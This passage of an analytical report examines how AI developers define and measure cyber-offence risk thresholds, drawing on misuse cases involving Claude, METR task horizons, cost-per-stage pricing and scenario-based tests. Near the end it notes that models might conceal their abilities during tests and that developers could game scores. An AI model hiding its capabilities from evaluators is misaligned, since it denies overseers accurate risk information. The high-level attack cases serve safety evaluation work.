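The risk score also doesn't measure how dangerous the person is, because part of it reflects how much Claude contributed. An expert who needs little help will tend to score low on that part even if their attacks do great damage. Guru and colleagues say their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

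The selection of accounts could narrow the gap further, because the accounts studied are likely to be more alike than attackers in general. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques, which probably left out many beginners who asked a few questions and gave up. The most careful professionals may have escaped detection or used models on their own computers.

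A count of techniques also doesn't measure how well someone uses them or on whom. A fake email that tricks a small shop and one that tricks a defence minister's office can count as the same technique. In Anthropic's own data, the Chinese espionage operation used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, but some low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues think the difference was the software the group had built, which let Claude link the stages of an attack and make decisions between them.

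Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network, and their average risk score was 56, compared with 47 for all accounts. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude during live attacks. This increase in less skilled users is better evidence than the comparison of 16 techniques with 20 that skill is becoming less important.

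### Small groups with large campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In it, Anthropic makes the much stronger claim that the main difference between state and non-state attackers is "no longer sophistication but intent". CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarized this by saying that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers.

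Anthropic bases its claim on a small number of detailed cases.

| Attacker, as Anthropic describes them | Targets | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations, mainly governments and defence companies | Stole email, identity records and software for a military drone's vision system |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Companies in several industries | Took data on about 200 organisations by breaking into one software provider |
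| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month |
| One French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) | 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations | Got inside at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal actor | About 30 AI companies in four days | Stole access keys from one AI vendor but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |

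The hacktivist, the best example of a small attacker with a wide reach, used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The attack worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist also built a search engine that let people look up members of a political movement in stolen data. Anthropic writes that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

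Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel, and says they "aren't typical". They show what some small groups can now achieve, but not how many groups try or how often they fail. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so small groups with better models might have achieved more.

Anthropic judged the effect of AI from the speed, scale and depth of each operation. It didn't test the attackers or observe them working without Claude, so the report has little evidence of how skilled the hacktivist was at the start. Someone who develops a new exploit with an AI model may already have been a good programmer.

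The students' case is also less surprising in the full report than in the press. CyberScoop's summary describes two Chinese undergraduates running an automated "exploit foundry", while Anthropic describes a larger group that included two computing undergraduates. One of them had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The group also collected material that matched the priorities of state intelligence. It is hard to say whether this was a student group that had reached a state's level of capability or part of the talent pool that a state ordinarily draws on.

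Anthropic qualifies its own claim. It found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. The attacks mostly relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software. States don't need their best methods to exploit these weaknesses, so the cases can't show whether small groups could match those methods.

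### Are the tiers merging?

If AI has removed the difference between attacker tiers, a developer might as well drop the tiers and just describe what the model can do, as OpenAI mostly does, and assume everyone will be able to use it. The range results partly support this. When a model can break into a well-built network for $168, an attacker's own hacking skill is a poor guide to which networks they can break into.

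The opposing view is that researchers have measured the wrong thing, because attackers may use similar techniques and even the same software but differ greatly in the harm they do. The cases in Anthropic's September report support this view more than its conclusion about intent does. The Russian group broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, then combined guest records with data from guests' devices to pursue people connected with Ukraine. A criminal with Claude might have managed the technical steps, but to benefit from them, the criminal would also have needed to know which guests mattered and have a use for what those guests knew.

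The criminals were less careful as well. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of one of his servers and the passwords to some of his tools. An intelligence service that regularly made such mistakes would lose access it had spent years building.

British officials have so far described an increase in attacks more than a change in their kind. In November 2026, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the AI tools gave attackers no capabilities that a typical attacker couldn't already get. This suggests that AI has mostly let attackers do more of what they already did, though the evidence is recent. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet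 observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes.

The NCSC's evidence has a weakness too, because it comes from incidents that organisations noticed and reported. A small group that used AI to work as quietly as a state would be unlikely to appear in it.

The gap between tiers could also change over time. *Anthropic AI cyberattacks*, from the British research institute BISI, argues that criminals will gain most at first, because legal and regulatory barriers slow states down, but that states will gain most once they adapt. The first claim looks doubtful for the states in Anthropic's reports. The Chinese group had automated most of its operation by September 2025, and the Russian group had AI agents that rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. The second claim is plausible, since a state can combine the same models with more computing power,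 more staff and information that nobody else has.

On balance, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's. Technical skill is becoming a worse way to divide attackers into tiers, at least for attacks on ordinary organisations. AI can also replace much of the staff and time that separate RAND's levels, but not the state resources.

Anyone who claims that the tiers are merging still needs the tiers, because showing that a hacktivist has reached the level of a state requires describing both levels and measuring the change.

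Better evidence would come from comparing what attackers achieve: how long they stay inside a network, how well defended it is, and how much damage they cause. Researchers would also need to know what each attacker could do before using AI. Anthropic has some of this information for the attackers it investigates, but its technique counts leave most of it out. As Aguirre and colleagues noted in May 2026, a significant gap remains in knowledge of how AI risks are distributed among attackers of different skill levels.

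## Proposals for wording that can be measured

Developers could make their cyber thresholds easier to test without waiting for better data on which attackers gain most from AI. METR has proposed measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, and Google DeepMind researchers have proposed measuring how much cheaper a model makes each stage of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum recommends describing specific attack scenarios, including the attacker.

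### Measuring the length of a task

METR wrote its example framework for a hypothetical developer that wants to follow the EU's Code of Practice. The August 2025 version has a single tier for cyber offence. A model reaches that tier if it "could autonomously execute damaging cyberattacks" for about the cost of hiring human experts, or less. METR makes this measurable by requiring that the model solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

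In November 2025, METR added a second tier for campaigns that last several days, with the threshold set at 40-hour challenges. At the first tier, the developer checks the identity of anyone who wants advanced hacking help, and might send other people's hacking requests to a weaker model. At the second tier, the developer also warns government cyber agencies and limits each customer's use enough to prevent a sustained campaign.

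METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure this kind of ability. Testers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, run the model on all the tasks, and fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and k sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task it completes half the time. A model reaches METR's first tier when h is at least eight hours. The choice of 50% matters because, if k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of only two hours.

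"50% reliability" can also describe two different kinds of model. One always solves half of the eight-hour challenges and never solves the rest. The other solves each challenge on about half of its attempts, so an attacker who can try ten times will almost certainly succeed.

METR doesn't give an hourly rate for the experts in its cost condition. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) compares an AI agent with people who cost €45 ($48.54) an hour, and at that rate eight hours of work would cost about $390. According to *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking*, GPT-5.5 solved an AISI puzzle in under 11 minutes for $1.73, while a human expert took about 12 hours, which would cost roughly $580 at the same rate. If that puzzle is at all typical, the cost condition will rarely keep a model below the tier.

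### How far models have passed eight hours

METR's first tier looked distant when METR wrote it. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) describes measurements from June 2025 in which the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and that horizon was doubling about every five months. The tier's eight hours is 80 times as long, or a little over six doublings, so at that pace models would have reached it around the start of 2028.

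They reached it by May 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth once AISI removed its limit on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Some of the apparent jump since 2025 may come from better testing, because Peters gave the models only one attempt at each task.

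It is harder to judge the newest models against METR's second tier. The longest task in the AISI set would take an expert 12 hours, so the set can't show whether a model could handle a 40-hour task. Models have since beaten AISI's hardest cyber range, but to use that result, testers would need to know how long the range takes a person. Such estimates can be unreliable. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. In one publication, it estimates that a 32-step attack on a company network would take a person 14 hours, but its estimate for The Last Ones, which appears to be the same range, is 20 hours.

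The number of tokens a tester allows can also determine whether a model reaches a threshold. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by Lyptus Research, which tested models against ten professional security experts. With two million tokens per task, the best models had a 50% horizon of about three hours. A higher token limit raised the estimate to 10.5 hours, which is past METR's first tier. METR expects testers to draw out the model's full ability but sets no spending limit. Anyone who sets one has to decide how much an attacker would spend, so a threshold that doesn't mention an attacker still depends on an assumption about the attacker's budget.

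METR's numbers are also low for the operations it describes. It says second-tier models could automate work that now requires "dedicated teams of elite security professionals", but its figure of 40 hours is one working week for one median expert. RAND's OC3 operation would take around 5,000 hours if its ten professionals worked for three months. A developer that used METR's number would probably add safeguards too early, which is better than adding them too late.

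The tasks may also cover only part of an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that they mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. A model could have a very long horizon on such tasks and still be poor at choosing victims or staying hidden.

METR writes that it doesn't believe the example framework reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that developers might need separate tiers for help to novices and help to experts. It refers readers to the Google DeepMind method for tiers based on uplift.

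### Pricing an attack stage by stage

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is AI sharply reducing the resources needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot of them. Finding a zero-day, for instance, can take specialists months, so most attackers can't do it. A model that did most of the research would remove that barrier for all of them.

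The researchers compare their method to the way economists measure inflation, by tracking the price of a basket of goods. It has four steps:

1. Choose a basket of typical attacks. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected types such as phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each attack. They divide an attack into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the final goal. At each stage they consider the time, labour and specialised knowledge required, and how hard it is to repeat the work against many targets.
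3. Build a test for each bottleneck and compare the model, or a person using it, with a baseline such as a person without AI.
4. Combine the savings into a "cost differential score", possibly giving more weight to common or critical attacks.

They tried the method on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of 50 challenges. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that the model couldn't significantly assist high-impact attacks. To estimate how much money it would save attackers, they would also need a price for each stage of an attack.

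The following example shows how prices could define an attacker tier. The attack is a break-in at a mid-sized company, and all the figures are invented.

| Stage | Cost without the model | Cost with the model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | $40,000 | $2,000 | 95% |
| Finding a flaw and writing an exploit | $400,000 | $4,000 | 99% |
| Getting the exploit into the network | $20,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
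| Moving through the network | $100,000 | $4,000 | 96% |
| Staying hidden and removing the data | $40,000 | $30,000 | 25% |
| Total | $600,000 | $50,000 | 92% |

Without the model, the attack fits the budget of RAND's OC3 operation (up to $1 million). The model makes the attack 12 times cheaper, but it still costs five times as much as an OC2 operation can spend. A developer could write the threshold as "The model brings the expected cost of a successful attack on this network below $10,000." The model in the example wouldn't cross that threshold, but it would meet the tenfold saving in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

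The example also shows why testers should look at whole attacks. Writing the exploit becomes 100 times cheaper, but that saving alone would cut the total only to $204,000. The five savings average 73%, well below the 92% saving on the whole attack, because an average gives the cheap stages as much weight as the expensive one. A single cost differential score could therefore understate or overstate the danger, depending on how it weights the stages.

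Prices are the weakest part of this method. A state that already has a stock of exploits saves nothing on the most expensive stage. A beginner may be unable to buy an exploit at any price because sellers don't trust strangers. Testers must also count failures. If an attempt costs $5,000 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $50,000 on average, and a beginner may run out of money or get caught before succeeding.

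### Describing a scenario

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness they exploit, their techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. These scenarios are meant to guide risk assessment and provide realistic test cases, and the Forum doesn't require developers to include them in thresholds. One threshold type it lists, the "outcome-based" threshold, comes close to including them, because the developer defines a harmful scenario and assesses how much the model contributes to it.

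Meta's thresholds are of this type. One covers a model that finds critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and exploits them before defenders can patch them. Another covers widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. Neither describes the attacker, but Microsoft's four levels do so from Medium upwards. At Medium, for example, the model helps a low-skilled actor with simple phishing and similar attacks. These levels are probably the closest any member comes to a full scenario, though Microsoft doesn't break the attack into stages.

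The Forum also sorts the available tests into five methods. Each suits some parts of a scenario better than others:

| Method | What testers do | Part of the scenario it tests best |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercise | Give the model a hacking puzzle with a clear goal | The weakness and the technique |
| Cyber range | Let the model attack a simulated network | The stages of the attack |
| Benchmark | Run standard questions or tasks on many models | Knowledge and single techniques |
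| Red-team exercise | Have security experts probe the model for dangerous help | Techniques the designers had not expected |
| Controlled trial | Compare people with and without the model | The attacker |

None of these methods measures the impact, so someone has to estimate it. The Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence. It lists five abilities that together may indicate that a model has crossed a threshold: planning attacks, finding zero-days, developing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target on its own. The model should do significantly better at each than other available resources.

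A developer could describe the attacker with more than a word such as "novice". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) grades attackers by attributes that include how long they pursue a goal, with separate tiers for less than a day and for one to seven days. It also puts the price of a high-end AI chip at roughly $40,000, which is more than RAND's OC1 or OC2 attacker could spend, although either could rent one. Time and money may describe an attacker better than skill does, since Guru and colleagues found that technical sophistication was a poor guide to the risk an attacker posed.

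However, a scenario covers very little. A model that fails to help a beginner attack a hospital might still help them attack a water company, and a developer can only rule out the scenarios it has thought of. The Forum acknowledges that comprehensive and realistic scenarios are hard to define. A developer may also be reluctant to publish a detailed scenario, because a good description of a feasible attack could help an attacker.

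### One vague threshold, rewritten three ways

Google DeepMind's original threshold was close to "The model helps an amateur carry out a severe attack." These are possible versions in each style, with invented numbers:

- **Task length:** "Working alone, and spending up to $1,000 per attempt, the model succeeds in half of its attempts at each of 20 unpublished attack tasks that take a median professional about eight hours."
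- **Cost:** "The model reduces the expected cost of a successful ransomware attack on our reference hospital network to under $1,000, from at least $100,000 without generative AI."
- **Scenario:** "A person with no security training, who has ten days and $1,000, uses the model to exploit a known flaw in a hospital group's remote-access system, take over the network and encrypt patient records, so that the hospitals cancel operations for a week. The model crosses the threshold if at least 5% of such people could take over a replica of the network and encrypt its records."

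The task-length version is the easiest to test, because testers can run the model hundreds of times without recruiting anyone. But it leaves out the amateur and the severity of the attack. A chatbot that can't solve an eight-hour task but coaches beginners through simple ransomware attacks would stay below this threshold, even though the original was meant to prevent exactly that kind of help.

The cost version replaces the amateur with anyone who has $1,000, RAND's limit for an OC1 operation. This makes sense if AI is replacing skill, and it covers a professional who wants to carry out many cheap attacks. But it leaves unclear whether someone with $1,000 and no experience would know what to do, and the result depends heavily on how the tester values the attacker's own time.

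The scenario version is the only one that preserves the original meaning, but it is the most expensive to test. Ruling out a 5% success rate would take about 60 volunteers, all of them failing, by the rule of three. Paying each volunteer $150 a day, roughly what volunteers earned in the penetration-testing experiment, would cost $90,000 in pay alone over ten working days. A two-week trial is feasible for a major release, but probably not for every update.

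A developer could reduce the cost by first running the agent alone, then recruiting volunteers only if the agent failed to take over the replica for less than $1,000. The scenario would then be the threshold, and the other two measures would be cheap early tests for it.

### Do precise tests invite gaming or expire?

Companies usually train to a test to get a higher score, and public hacking puzzles are vulnerable to this. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models may succeed because their training data included the solutions, a problem Rodriguez and colleagues commissioned new challenges to avoid. In a safety test, however, an inflated score makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which leads to unnecessary safeguards.

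More worryingly, a developer that wants a low score could limit the model's tokens, give it poor tools, or train it to avoid the tested tasks but not similar ones. The Lyptus study's results of three hours and 10.5 hours show how much the token budget alone can change a score. A precise threshold should therefore state the budget, and someone other than the developer should choose the tasks. The Forum also mentions that models might conceal their abilities during a test, which would be hard to prevent with better wording.

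Precise tests go out of date quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July, shortly before an American deadline for new testing standards, that models were improving faster than cyber benchmarks. Keeping the tasks private doesn't solve this. In Rodriguez and colleagues' paper, Gemini 2.0 solved none of the twelve hardest challenges, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had solved eleven of what appear to be the same twelve. Measurements also become less precise near the top of a test's range. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's general tasks, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

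An outdated test is a much smaller problem than an outdated threshold. METR's eight-hour mark was still useful when models passed it, because a developer using it would have had to add safeguards at that point. Setting the next mark is difficult when new models solve all the available tasks.

A threshold can become outdated if real-world defenses change. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out how much AI helps defenders. If hospitals use AI to find and fix their flaws, a test replica of a hospital from 2026 will be easier to attack than a real hospital in 2028, and a developer that never updates the replica will overestimate the danger. Updating it every year would fix this, but the developer could no longer compare models over time. The developer could instead test models on both versions, using the original to track progress and the updated one to decide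 on safeguards.

METR's example tier for biological weapons suggests a way to avoid some of this work. A model is presumed to have reached the tier if it scores about as well on biology tests as three models whose developers had already taken precautions, unless better evidence shows otherwise. A developer could do the same for hacking by choosing a reference model, such as Mythos Preview, and running each new set of tasks on both that model and the one being assessed. The tasks could then change every few months while the standard stayed the same. But the comparison would carry over any mistake in the original judgement of the reference model, and it wouldn't show which attackers either model helps.
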